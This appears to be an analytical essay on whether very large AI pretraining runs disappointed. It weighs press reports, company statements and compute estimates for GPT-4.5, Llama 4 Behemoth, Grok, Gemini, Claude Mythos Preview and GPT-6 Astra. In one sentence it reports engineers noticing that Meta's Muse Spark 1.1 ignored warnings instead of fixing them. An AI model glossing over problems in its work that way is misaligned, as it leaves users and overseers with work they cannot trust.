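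Once the teacher model is on sale, competitors can also train on its outputs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A company can prevent this by keeping its largest model in-house, but then it has to recover the cost of that model entirely through the improvements it brings to the company's other models.

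## Case reports of large models that fell short

A shortage of good text, a faulty training system or a better use for the money could each explain why a large model disappoints. Reports on particular models give some idea of which of these happened. Most are press stories that rely on unnamed staff, and much of the rest comes from outside analysts or companies with a product to sell, so it matters who made each claim and how they would know.

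### GPT-4.5

OpenAI developed GPT-4.5 under the code name Orion, and for most of that time outsiders expected it to become GPT-5. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, expected it by mid-2024. In December 2024, with the model still unreleased, people close to the project explained the delay to the Wall Street Journal, whose report TechSpot summarised. After 18 months of work, OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, which had not gone well. The first was so slow that a full-scale run looked likely to take an extremely long time, which would raise the cost. OpenAI had also concluded that the public internet didn't hold enough varied, high-quality text to make the model noticeably smarter.

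According to the same account, OpenAI tried to fill the gap by hiring people to write new code and solve mathematics problems, and by generating synthetic data with o1, its first reasoning model. The hired writers can't have added much to the total. A thousand people writing 5,000 words a day produce about 6.7 million tokens, so a billion tokens would take them 150 days. Matching the 13 trillion tokens that outsiders estimate for GPT-4 would take more than 5,000 years. But in a week or two they could write tens of millions of tokens, which Epoch AI estimates is about what DeepSeek needed to begin R1's reasoning training. Hiring writers therefore makes much more sense for post-training, or for a few specialist subjects, than for making up a general shortage of text.

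OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists its parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Outside experts quoted by Kahn guessed that it had 4 to 5 trillion parameters, compared with perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Its knowledge cutoff was October 2023, 16 months before the launch, which fits the reports of a long project.

OpenAI seemed unsure how to describe GPT-4.5. It wrote in the technical paper released with the model that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", then deleted the line within hours. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of today's AI methods, called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger". By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that internal testers found the model warm, natural and good at creative writing.

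Kahn reports that GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on tests of general knowledge, but only slightly on problems posed in different languages. Many early users found it worse at mathematics, coding and logic than the reasoning models that OpenAI and DeepSeek had already released. These results are roughly what one would expect if the large pretraining run worked but the model never got the new reasoning training. If the pretraining had gone badly wrong, general knowledge should have been one of the first areas to suffer.

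#### OpenAI's own account

In April 2025, OpenAI published a recorded discussion with three of the people who built GPT-4.5. ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5* (2025), a software vendor's summary of that discussion, reports that the two-year project aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4 and achieved its goals.

"Ten times smarter" has no obvious unit of measurement. Given OpenAI's numbering convention, it most likely means performing as well as one would predict from about ten times GPT-4's compute. OpenAI could have met that goal and still released a disappointing product.

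The engineers' recollections match the Journal's story in several places. One recalled that the estimated finishing time on their status tracker had kept changing, from about two years to something tangible, and that fixing a few problems had made training much faster. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute, so the team had to train across several, and that GPT-4.5 was at the limit of what the old software could handle. The run was apparently too slow at first, as the Journal's sources had said in December, but the team then fixed much of the problem.

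They also agree about data. The engineers said that compute had been OpenAI's main limit up to GPT-4, but that some kinds of data had become the tighter limit with GPT-4.5. Deciphr AI lists data efficiency, or learning more from the same text, among the discussion's main themes. One speaker expected progress to come from many small improvements of 10% or 20% each, as it already had in the use of compute. If such gains multiply without overlapping, about eight improvements of 15% would have the same effect as the threefold increase in text that a balanced run with ten times the compute needs. That would be a modest target for a large laboratory over a few years.

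#### Where the accounts conflict

Accounts conflict most sharply over whether GPT-4.5 was a failed GPT-5. According to Kahn, the two former employees said that OpenAI had meant Orion to be GPT-5, but that it never improved enough across the board to justify the name. Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, gave Big Technology a different explanation at the launch. He said OpenAI predicts what an order of magnitude more compute and better efficiency will bring, names the model accordingly, and found that "this model aligns with what 4.5 would be."

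Chen's answer doesn't contradict the former employees on the original plan. A company can hope for a GPT-5, measure the result and then choose a lower version number. But the run could not have provided a hundred times GPT-4's compute, which is what a full generation would have required. The top of Epoch AI's ranges for the run is 100,000 GPUs for 165 days. At 400 trillion FLOP per second each, they would do about 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, so a full generation would have required about 2 × 10^27, more than three times what the run could provide. Anyone inside OpenAI who expected a full generation's improvement was counting on better methods to make up the difference.

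If efficiency gains count, better methods might have made up the rest of a full generation's increase in compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow considers the assumption that efficiency improves fourfold a year. Over two years that is a factor of 16, which combined with ten times the raw compute gives a 160-fold increase in effective compute, more than a full generation. OpenAI has never published enough to show whether its version numbers counted efficiency gains, so the model's version number isn't enough to determine whether it fell short.

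The accounts also differ on whether the earlier runs failed. The Journal's sources described at least two runs that went badly, while OpenAI's engineers mentioned "a number of very large de-risking runs", meaning trial runs to find problems before the main one. These may be the same runs. A trial run that uncovers a serious problem has served its purpose, but someone who hears only that it went wrong could easily mistake it for an expensive failure.

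Timing may also explain part of the difference. One of the engineers estimated that runs that looked really bad turned out to be fine about half the time. Someone who spoke to a reporter while the run looked bad, or left soon after, would honestly describe a run in trouble. More than two dozen key executives left OpenAI in 2024, according to TechSpot, so plenty of people had a partial view. The engineers who spoke in April 2025 had seen the whole run, but their chief executive, Sam Altman, led the conversation and OpenAI published it, so they were unlikely to call the project a failure.

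Neither side has given the loss that OpenAI predicted before the GPT-4.5 run, the one number that would settle the matter. Based on the available evidence, OpenAI had both a data shortage and a slow training system, though it overcame much of the slowness, and the strongest reason for the poor reception was that reasoning models arrived while GPT-4.5 was still in development.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

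In April 2025, Meta called Behemoth "one of the smartest LLMs in the world" and its most powerful model yet, and said it beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. Meta also presented Behemoth as a teacher model for the smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, which it released that month.

One pass over Behemoth's 30 trillion training tokens takes about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 1.4 times as much as Meta's previous run, the largest Llama 3 model. Behemoth's mixture-of-experts design should have made better use of each FLOP, but Meta was relying on better design and data for most of the improvement, and outside analysts think it made mistakes in both.

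The Wall Street Journal's May report on the model's delays also said that Meta staff questioned whether Behemoth improved enough on earlier versions to justify a public release, according to RTÉ's *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model*. Meta had first scheduled the launch for April, to coincide with its first AI conference for developers. Nusca adds that Meta had never publicly committed to a date and didn't comment on the story, and that senior executives blamed the team that had built the Llama 4 models. This is good evidence of unhappiness inside Meta but poor evidence about why the model fell short, since executives who blame a team may know little about what it got wrong.

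The most detailed explanation comes from outside the company, from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and data-centre industries. In July 2025, Patel and colleagues at the firm named four main causes: chunked attention, a mid-run change in how the model assigned tokens to experts, poor data quality and badly organised experiments. They present these as their own beliefs and don't name their sources.

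#### Chunked attention

In ordinary attention, each token can draw on every earlier token. A text of n tokens therefore has about n²/2 pairs, so long texts take a lot of computation. Chunked attention cuts the text into blocks of c tokens and limits each token to earlier tokens in its own block, which leaves about n × c/2 pairs. With 64,000 tokens and blocks of 8,000, the number of pairs falls from about 2 billion to 256 million. Chunking also saves memory, because the layers that use it can discard earlier blocks.

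The drawback of this saving appears at the edges of the blocks. The table shows which tokens each layer can use, with blocks of only four tokens for illustration. It also includes the sliding window, a common alternative in which every token attends to earlier tokens over the same distance.

| Token being processed | Ordinary attention | Chunked attention | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th | 1 to 8 | 5 to 8 | 5 to 8 |
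| 9th | 1 to 9 | 9 only | 6 to 9 |
| 10th | 1 to 10 | 9 and 10 | 7 to 10 |

With chunked attention, the 9th token starts a new block, so it can't attend even to the token just before it. Adding more layers of the same kind doesn't help, because nothing from the first two blocks ever reaches the third. With a sliding window, each added layer lets a token draw on information from three tokens further back. The 9th token draws on the 6th, which in the layer below drew on the 3rd.

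Meta therefore mixed in some layers with ordinary attention, which carry all the information between blocks. Patel and colleagues think this wasn't enough for reasoning models, which work through a problem by writing a long chain of intermediate steps. Once the chain is longer than a block, only those few layers connect the new block to the earlier steps. Patel and colleagues add that Meta lacked proper tests for long texts and so couldn't tell that the design would hurt reasoning.

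This explanation is attractive because it makes sense of Meta's claims in April. Many science and mathematics tests consist of short questions, and a model that answers them directly may never reach the end of its first block. Behemoth could have done well on these tests and still been a bad basis for a reasoning model, at a time when every leading company wanted one. But nobody outside Meta has compared Behemoth with an otherwise identical model that used another kind of attention, so the size of the damage is unknown.

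#### The other three causes

Patel and colleagues say that Meta switched from expert choice to token choice partway through the run and ended up with a meaningfully worse model than if it had used token choice throughout. They don't consider the switch itself unusual, since most models trained with expert choice need to finish with token choice. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's unnamed source also blamed Llama 4's routing, but both accounts may come from the same rumour, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

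The problem with the data was its quality. In the middle of the run, Meta switched from public collections such as Common Crawl to text from its own web crawler. Patel and colleagues consider a private crawl generally better, but Meta had never tested its cleaning process at that scale and struggled to remove junk and duplicates. Changing the text partway through also makes a run harder to supervise, because a jump in the training loss could mean that the new text is worse, that it is just harder to predict, or that something else has broken. A general shortage of text can't have forced the switch, since Behemoth used only a small part of what was available.

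The fourth cause was management. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta had competing research directions and no leader to choose between them, and some design choices went into Behemoth without proper ablations. Engineers normally use an ablation to test a design choice. They train two small models that differ only in that choice, then repeat the comparison at a few larger sizes. A test model with a thousandth of Behemoth's compute would have occupied the same 32,000 GPUs for only about 70 minutes. But it might not have exposed the trouble with chunked attention, because such a small model can hardly reason over long texts even without it.

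These four causes are plausible, and published research on routing and duplicated text supports the claim that such mistakes do harm. But the account comes from a single outside firm, which doesn't estimate how much each cause mattered. If the account is right, Behemoth fell short more because of bad decisions made under pressure than because of any limit on scaling.

#### What Meta built next

Behemoth still had some use, because Meta trained Scout and Maverick to imitate it. Patel and colleagues point out that this let the two smaller models avoid some of Behemoth's design flaws, although neither was the best of its size.

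Meta then rebuilt its AI organisation. It spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a data company, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Patel and colleagues interpret the purchase partly as an attempt to fix the data problems behind Llama 4. The first model from the new organisation, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Kan and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, found that it trailed two Chinese open-weight models of about the same age, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. They attributed this to Meta having started again with a new team. By July, they judged the updated Muse Spark 1.1 to be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 for general work, though some of their engineers noticed that it ignored warnings instead of fixing them.

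### Grok 4

Grok 4 belongs on this list because xAI spent so much on it, roughly $500 million by Epoch AI's estimate. At $2 per GPU-hour and 35% of an H100's peak speed, that would buy about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, six times the compute needed for one pass over Behemoth's data. Any lead Grok 4 had at its July 2025 release was short. GPT-5 followed in August and very likely took less compute to train.

Grok 4 is weak evidence about very large pretraining runs, though. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese report on its successor, describes Grok 5's planned 6 trillion parameters as double those of the base model behind both Grok 3 and Grok 4. If Grok 4 was no larger than Grok 3, xAI probably spent much of the extra compute on post-training. In that case, Grok 4's results suggest that spending heavily on reasoning doesn't guarantee a lead either.

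The best evidence of disappointment comes from the company's own staff. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* reported that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective, and that some xAI staff were using Anthropic's Claude for coding. The sources were anonymous, but people are usually good judges of the tools they use every day. Their complaints concern Grok nine months after Grok 4's release, and they don't explain why it was weaker. No one has published a detailed account of what, if anything, went wrong with Grok 4.

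### Delays in 2026

#### Gemini 3.5 Pro

In 2026, Google trailed both Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. Southern (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*, notes that Google had said it expected to release Gemini 3.5 Pro by mid-July. Leaks raised hopes much further. 华尔街见闻's *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱* describes rumours of a launch within 48 hours, a model that could take in 2 million tokens at once, and internal scores well above those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

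The next day, Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind schedule. Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Google was still trying to improve the model's abilities, particularly in coding. *推迟发布旗舰AI模型，谷歌重挫4.44%* (陈, 2026) adds that Google updated the training data at the end of June to improve performance, but that the results fell short of expectations. Alphabet's shares closed 4.44% lower.

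Google changed the data in late June, and by 16 July its staff knew that the result was disappointing. That is at most about three weeks, and a large pretraining run usually takes one to three months. The attempted fix therefore almost certainly came after pretraining, though the problem could have started earlier. Google probably kept its pretrained model and changed the data for a later stage of training, such as fine-tuning on code.

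Bloomberg's sources also complained of bureaucracy, too little computing power and the loss of talented staff, according to 华尔街见闻. Even insiders who see these problems clearly can't easily tell how much each one contributed to a low coding score. Some outside support for the score came a week before Bloomberg's story, when Kan and colleagues wrote that Gemini 3.5 Pro was "not even Opus level on coding", referring to Anthropic's Claude Opus models.

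#### Grok 5

Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX and its AI division xAI, promised more for Grok 5 than any other company head in these cases promised for a model. In November 2025, he told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters and understand live video, and gave it a 10% chance of achieving artificial general intelligence. He also said it would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure. xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026.

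According to 凤凰网, Musk said in April 2026 that xAI was training seven models at its newest data centre, including one with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5. By early December, none had been released as Grok 5. xAI was still testing Grok 4.8, a smaller step, which Musk admitted was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5. He thought Grok 5 should beat Opus 5.5, perhaps after another two or three months.

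Musk gave a software rewrite as one reason for Grok 4.8's slow development, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). xAI replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used packages for training and running models, with its own programs in C and C++. It also made extensive changes to its fine-tuning examples. EconoTimes reports that the rewrite covered reinforcement learning and inference, while 凤凰网 includes training software in general and puts the work at six to eight months. The rewrite would have delayed pretraining only if it was as broad as 凤凰网 reports.

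As head of the company, Musk knows whether it rewrote its software, but a rewrite is also a convenient explanation because it suggests the problem is over. The dates don't fit this explanation very well either. If the work finished around the time Musk described it, in November or early December, it began between March and June, when the first deadline had passed or was about to. In that case, something else must have caused at least part of the original delay, possibly the network trouble Constantin described, which kept SpaceX from connecting its older data centre to the newer ones.

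xAI seems to have been constrained by more than hardware. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* describes how the company rented gas turbines to get its data centres running faster than its rivals could. But by March 2026, CleanTechnica's *Total Mess at Elon Musk’s xAI, “Not Built Right” and “Being Rebuilt”* described a company that was being rebuilt. xAI added chips faster than it built the software and teams to use them well. Writing new software may eventually help, but it also means giving up programs that thousands of outside users have tested. Even in a widely used package, mistakes can be hard to find, as OpenAI's long hunt for a bug in torch.sum shows.

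In November, Musk said that Grok 4.8's scores were improving during reinforcement learning but that the model was not impressive in its current state. This admission is more believable than the promises about Grok 5 because it did nothing to help the company's image.

### The causes compared

The table lists the causes people have named for each model's shortfall. A dash means that the accounts above include no cause of that kind.

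| Model | Data | Training system | Design or management | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Too little good text | Slow at first | – | Reasoning models |
| Behemoth | Badly cleaned web crawl | – | Chunked attention, routing, untested choices | DeepSeek |
| Grok 4 | – | – | – | GPT-5 |
| Muse Spark | – | – | New team | DeepSeek, Kimi |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | New data helped too little | Too few chips | Bureaucracy, departures | Anthropic, OpenAI |
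| Grok 4.8 and 5 | Revised fine-tuning examples | Rewritten software | – | Anthropic |

Only the last column is complete, partly because reporters and customers rarely call a model disappointing unless they have seen something better. Of the three data problems described in any detail, only GPT-4.5's was a shortage of text in the usual sense. Meta had plenty of text but cleaned it badly, and Google apparently needed better material for one skill.

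A list like this includes only failures that someone has disclosed. Reporters could call dozens of former OpenAI staff in 2024, and Musk discusses unfinished models in public, but a company with loyal or frightened employees can shelve a model without anyone outside finding out. The list therefore overrepresents companies that leak. It also overrepresents causes that staff notice, such as bureaucracy and missed deadlines, compared with causes they may never notice, such as a rounding error that made the model slightly worse.

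These failures are also hard to compare with successes, because hardly anyone writes a post-mortem of a successful run. Even Gemini 2.5, which did well, needed repeated rollbacks during training. If every large run has some trouble with its web text, investigators will find dirty web text in every failed run, whether or not it caused the failure.

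## Whether larger runs fall below the trend

One way to test whether larger runs still bring the expected gains is to predict a large model's scores from those of other models and see whether it falls short. This is a fairer test than case reports, which can't settle the question alone. Predicting from training compute tests whether another tenfold increase brings as much improvement as earlier ones did, while predicting from the release date tests whether AI as a whole is improving as fast as before.

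According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period, the compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. The best scores were rising mainly because of better methods, so a very large model could perform exactly as well as its compute predicted and still score below smaller models of the same age.

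### GPT-4.5 against the Llama 3 models

The blogger tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to predict how well GPT-4.5 should score given its compute. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Methods had little time to improve in that period, so tmychow assumed that differences in the models' scores came mostly from compute. tmychow fitted a curve to the eight models' compute and benchmark scores, and GPT-4.5 scored on or above it.

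OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so tmychow took it to be ten times GPT-4's and estimated GPT-4's in three ways:

- from leaked figures for the model's size and data, 6 × 280 billion parameters × 13 trillion tokens ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP;
- from leaked figures for the hardware, 25,000 chips × 90 days × 312 trillion FLOP per second × 33% utilisation ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP;
- from OpenAI's habit of multiplying compute by 100 with each generation, 100 × GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

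These estimates agree well enough, and tmychow settled on 2.5 × 10^25. The tenfold step to GPT-4.5 is much less certain. At 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip, Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run give 5 to 23 times GPT-4's compute. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, the expected gain over GPT-4 is about a third smaller at the low figure and about a third larger at the high one, in which case a model that seemed to be on the curve could be below it.

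The curve is also fitted to a single family of models, Llama, and tmychow had to extend it to about seven times the compute of the largest one. Three of the eight models have the same size, 70 billion parameters, so there are fewer than eight independent points. GPT-4.5 came from a different developer, OpenAI, and used newer methods. If those methods were better, GPT-4.5 might beat the Llama curve even if the extra compute helped less than expected.

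To allow for newer methods, tmychow did a second calculation starting from GPT-4 and assuming that efficiency had improved fourfold a year. The results were very similar, but the fourfold rate is one more guess. A commenter on the post noted that post-training had also become more effective between generations, and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks. Neither calculation separates out its contribution, and nobody can do so without access to the base models.

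This is rough evidence, but it counts against the idea that pretraining had stopped working. OpenAI's later chart of pretraining losses, which shows GPT-4.5 close to the much newer GPT-5.5, also counts against that idea. But GPT-4.5 did badly against other models of its time. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and that "from OpenAI's perspective, this is a big disaster."

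### GPT-5 and the effect of frequent releases

GPT-4 had seemed a huge advance partly because people compared it with GPT-3.5. By the time GPT-4.5 came out, few people were still comparing new models with the GPT-4 of March 2023. They had since used several updates of it, as well as GPT-4 Turbo, many versions of GPT-4o and the first reasoning models. tmychow estimates that the best models of mid-2024 were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and about as good or better.

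Suppose a company's best score on a test rises steadily from 20% to 80% over two years. If the company releases one model at the end of that time, customers see a gain of 60 points. If it releases eight, evenly spaced, each improves on the last by 7.5 points and none looks like a big advance, although progress has been just as fast.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a real example of this. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR's figures were about 5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour and a half for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-5's horizon was only 1.5 times that of o3, which was four months older, but 27 times that of GPT-4.

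Most people noticed the smaller step, and the first reaction on X was largely disappointment. Some users now expected much more powerful AI to arrive later than they had forecast, and a few talked about the end of pretraining. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford called the model an incremental step on benchmarks and "meh" in the opinion of experts. It scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on fixing software and below Grok 4 on a test of abstract puzzles. The mathematician Daniel Litt didn't find it noticeably better at mathematics.

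But Wildeford did not lengthen his own forecast, because METR's result for GPT-5's time horizon fell well within the range he had predicted. He had estimated 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. He kept 2033 as his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas.

But that interval was very wide. Time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the interval covers almost a year of progress. The result was about two and a half months behind his central estimate. It rules out a collapse in the rate of progress but not a mild slowdown.

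A commenter on Wildeford's post argued that a result exactly on trend should still move a forecast a little. Such forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, which makes the mean later than the median. A result that confirms the trend doesn't change the mean but narrows the spread, so the median moves slightly later, toward the mean. By this argument, someone who moved their median a few months later because of GPT-5 may have been reasonable, but a change of many years would need other evidence.

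After OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some people expected reinforcement learning to improve models extremely quickly during 2025. Wildeford thought GPT-5 did rule that out, because it would have been far better if they had been right.

Its implications for pretraining were less clear. GPT-5 answered so quickly that Wildeford doubted OpenAI had built it on GPT-4.5. He thought OpenAI might have preferred a smaller, faster base, or the larger base might not have helped. The second possibility would have been a strong sign of poor returns. Some sceptics went further, arguing that OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to build a model much larger and better than GPT-4. OpenAI's shortage of chips was a simpler explanation at the time, and by September 2026 the company had trained a larger model.

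### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, at first only for selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports "a striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic measured the leap with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. A straight line through the scores of eight earlier Anthropic models rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

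It is much harder to say whether progress had become faster. Anthropic fitted one line to the models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9-fold. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3-fold, but the 67.4 figure depends mostly on two models released two months apart. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* adds that the result depends on which benchmarks are used, and that few were still hard enough to be useful.

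Easy benchmarks can also hide a large improvement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examines why some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at attacking computer systems. Some of the tests had used an earlier version of Mythos, which was about equal to GPT-5.5. Others were so easy that neither model had much room to score higher. Newer, harder tests showed a large gap between the two models.

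One of the harder tests is a simulated attack on a network, in which a model has to complete 32 steps in a row. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in at least one of its ten attempts. Even so, according to the same analysis, Mythos could be either on trend or several months ahead in cybersecurity.

#### Size, methods or help from AI

There have been three competing explanations for the jump since April. The first is that Anthropic pretrained a larger model. *Excerpts and notes* describes Mythos as a "new big base model" and says its improvement on factual recall is therefore unsurprising.

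Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, also expected larger or better pretraining to account for much of the gain. He guessed that Anthropic had used around 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's total supply of computing power rather than on anything known about the run.

A run of that size would have been roughly on the long-term trend for the industry's largest runs. But Anthropic's index compares Mythos with the company's earlier models. If Anthropic had been using less compute than the leaders and then caught up, its scores could have jumped above the trend set by its earlier models without any change in what a given amount of compute can do.

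Anthropic credits human research. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that they had made the advances without significant help from AI, since the models available at the time were less capable. It gave outside reviewers details that it didn't make public. Crediting human research doesn't rule out a larger run, because people may have done the research that made a larger run work well.

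An Anthropic staff survey drew attention to the idea that AI sped up the work. In the informal Slack poll, 130 volunteers from the technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic treated the number cautiously. It calculated that overall progress would be less than twice as fast, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and that doubling the pace would take about ten times as much uplift.

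Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagrees with both numbers. Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. If it were, he estimates progress would be 1.75 times as fast, so he expects a given amount of extra labour to speed up progress much more than Anthropic expects.

This dispute is more about the models after Mythos than Mythos itself, because a model can't have helped with the research that produced it. The first evidence is Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later and was only 1.0 point above the old line, within the usual variation. A general improvement in methods should have helped Opus 4.7 as well, so this slightly favours size as the explanation for Mythos. But with only nine days between the releases, Anthropic may not have had time to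 use the new methods in both models.

### The large runs at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI was training a new generation of models at about the same time. The Information reported on March 24, 2026 that the company had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud. Altman told staff to expect a "very strong model" within a few weeks. Twelve days earlier, he had told a conference that OpenAI was training a model in Abilene, Texas, that he thought would be the best in the world, "hopefully by a lot", according to *GPT-6*, a page that collects remarks about the model.

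These remarks may describe the same run or two different ones. Neither includes a parameter count, token count or amount of compute. Outsiders know that Spud existed and that Altman was pleased with it, but without those figures they can't compare it with any scaling trend.

More is known about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it came from OpenAI's largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. Each GPU does about 10^15 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation, so 100,000 of them would need about 109 days to reach the 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP that Our World in Data reported for Astra. That makes the estimate plausible.

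OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model a "generational leap". This is strong evidence that a very large run can succeed, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from pretraining. OpenAI credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. The scores are also so close to 100% that these tests can't measure how much better a still larger model would be.

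Astra may not even have been OpenAI's largest pretraining run. According to a July 2026 SemiAnalysis memo described in Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model called Doug. An X user who follows OpenAI closely said that Doug and GPT-6 were different models. If so, a good deal of Astra's compute may have gone into reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis also believes that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on base models from the GPT-4o era, though OpenAI has never confirmed this.

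Google took a similar course. Its parent company, Alphabet, announced in July 2026 that it had started pretraining Gemini 4 and called the run its most ambitious so far, according to FutureSearch. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the first large model of that generation 53 points on its intelligence index, level with Astra. Google's previous large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had scored 30.

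The 23-point gap would have looked smaller if Google had released large models more often. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper model, was 12 points behind Argon, so customers already had almost half of the improvement. Argon also generated more than twice as many tokens per task as Astra (62,000 against 27,000), so some of its score probably comes from using more compute on each answer.

Google DeepMind has come closer than the other companies to explaining such a result. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Argon scored above the trend on Google DeepMind's internal capabilities index, and the company credited more compute and organisational investment. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some of the work. The explanation doesn't separate pretraining from other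 uses of compute, but it is direct evidence from a developer that spending more on a model put it above the trend.

A month later, the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses that term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Self-improvement in this broad sense is compatible with the report's finding that AI had automated some tasks, but a "major factor" should produce some noticeable acceleration. The report is the better evidence on Argon because it formally assesses that model, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking about the lab's recent progress in general.

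### How the forecasts turned out

Companies did not stop building larger models, despite headlines in late 2024 that scaling was dead. OpenAI and Google both said in 2026 that they were carrying out their largest runs yet. The headlines were partly right about 2025, because reasoning methods offered cheaper gains and companies invested in them first, but it was wrong to infer that pretraining had nothing more to offer.

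Some people predicted the return to larger runs. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, said that pretraining would pick up again once the returns from reasoning slowed. Rohan Pandey, who had also worked at OpenAI, pointed out that the new data centres took time to build. tmychow argued in early 2025 that companies would come back to pretraining for economic reasons. Reinforcement learning has to cover each kind of work that customers want, which becomes expensive, and long reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. At some point, a larger model that reaches the same answer in fewer tokens becomes cheaper. Companies did come back, though none has published the calculation behind its decision.

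Epoch AI's forecast of September 2025 is the easiest to score. In it, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but warned that good data and reinforcement-learning problems might be too scarce. OpenAI has said that Astra was its largest run ever, which is enough to count the forecast as correct without an outside estimate of compute. Epoch AI did not predict whether the growth would come from pretraining or reinforcement learning, and that is still unknown.

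You made a more precise forecast when he told Transformer in 2025 that there would be no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Some people already suspected then that xAI had done one, though other estimates put its run nearer 10^26. The estimate for Astra is only 6% below the threshold, but even Epoch AI's best estimates can be off by a factor of three, and this one may include a lot of reinforcement learning. Greenblatt's guess for Mythos is exactly 10^27 FLOP and is even less certain.

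The hardware for such a run existed. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one site could do that many runs each month. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP per run, the site would reach 10^27 FLOP in about ten weeks. Several companies were training very large models in 2026, so You's forecast was probably too cautious, but nobody outside those companies can prove it.

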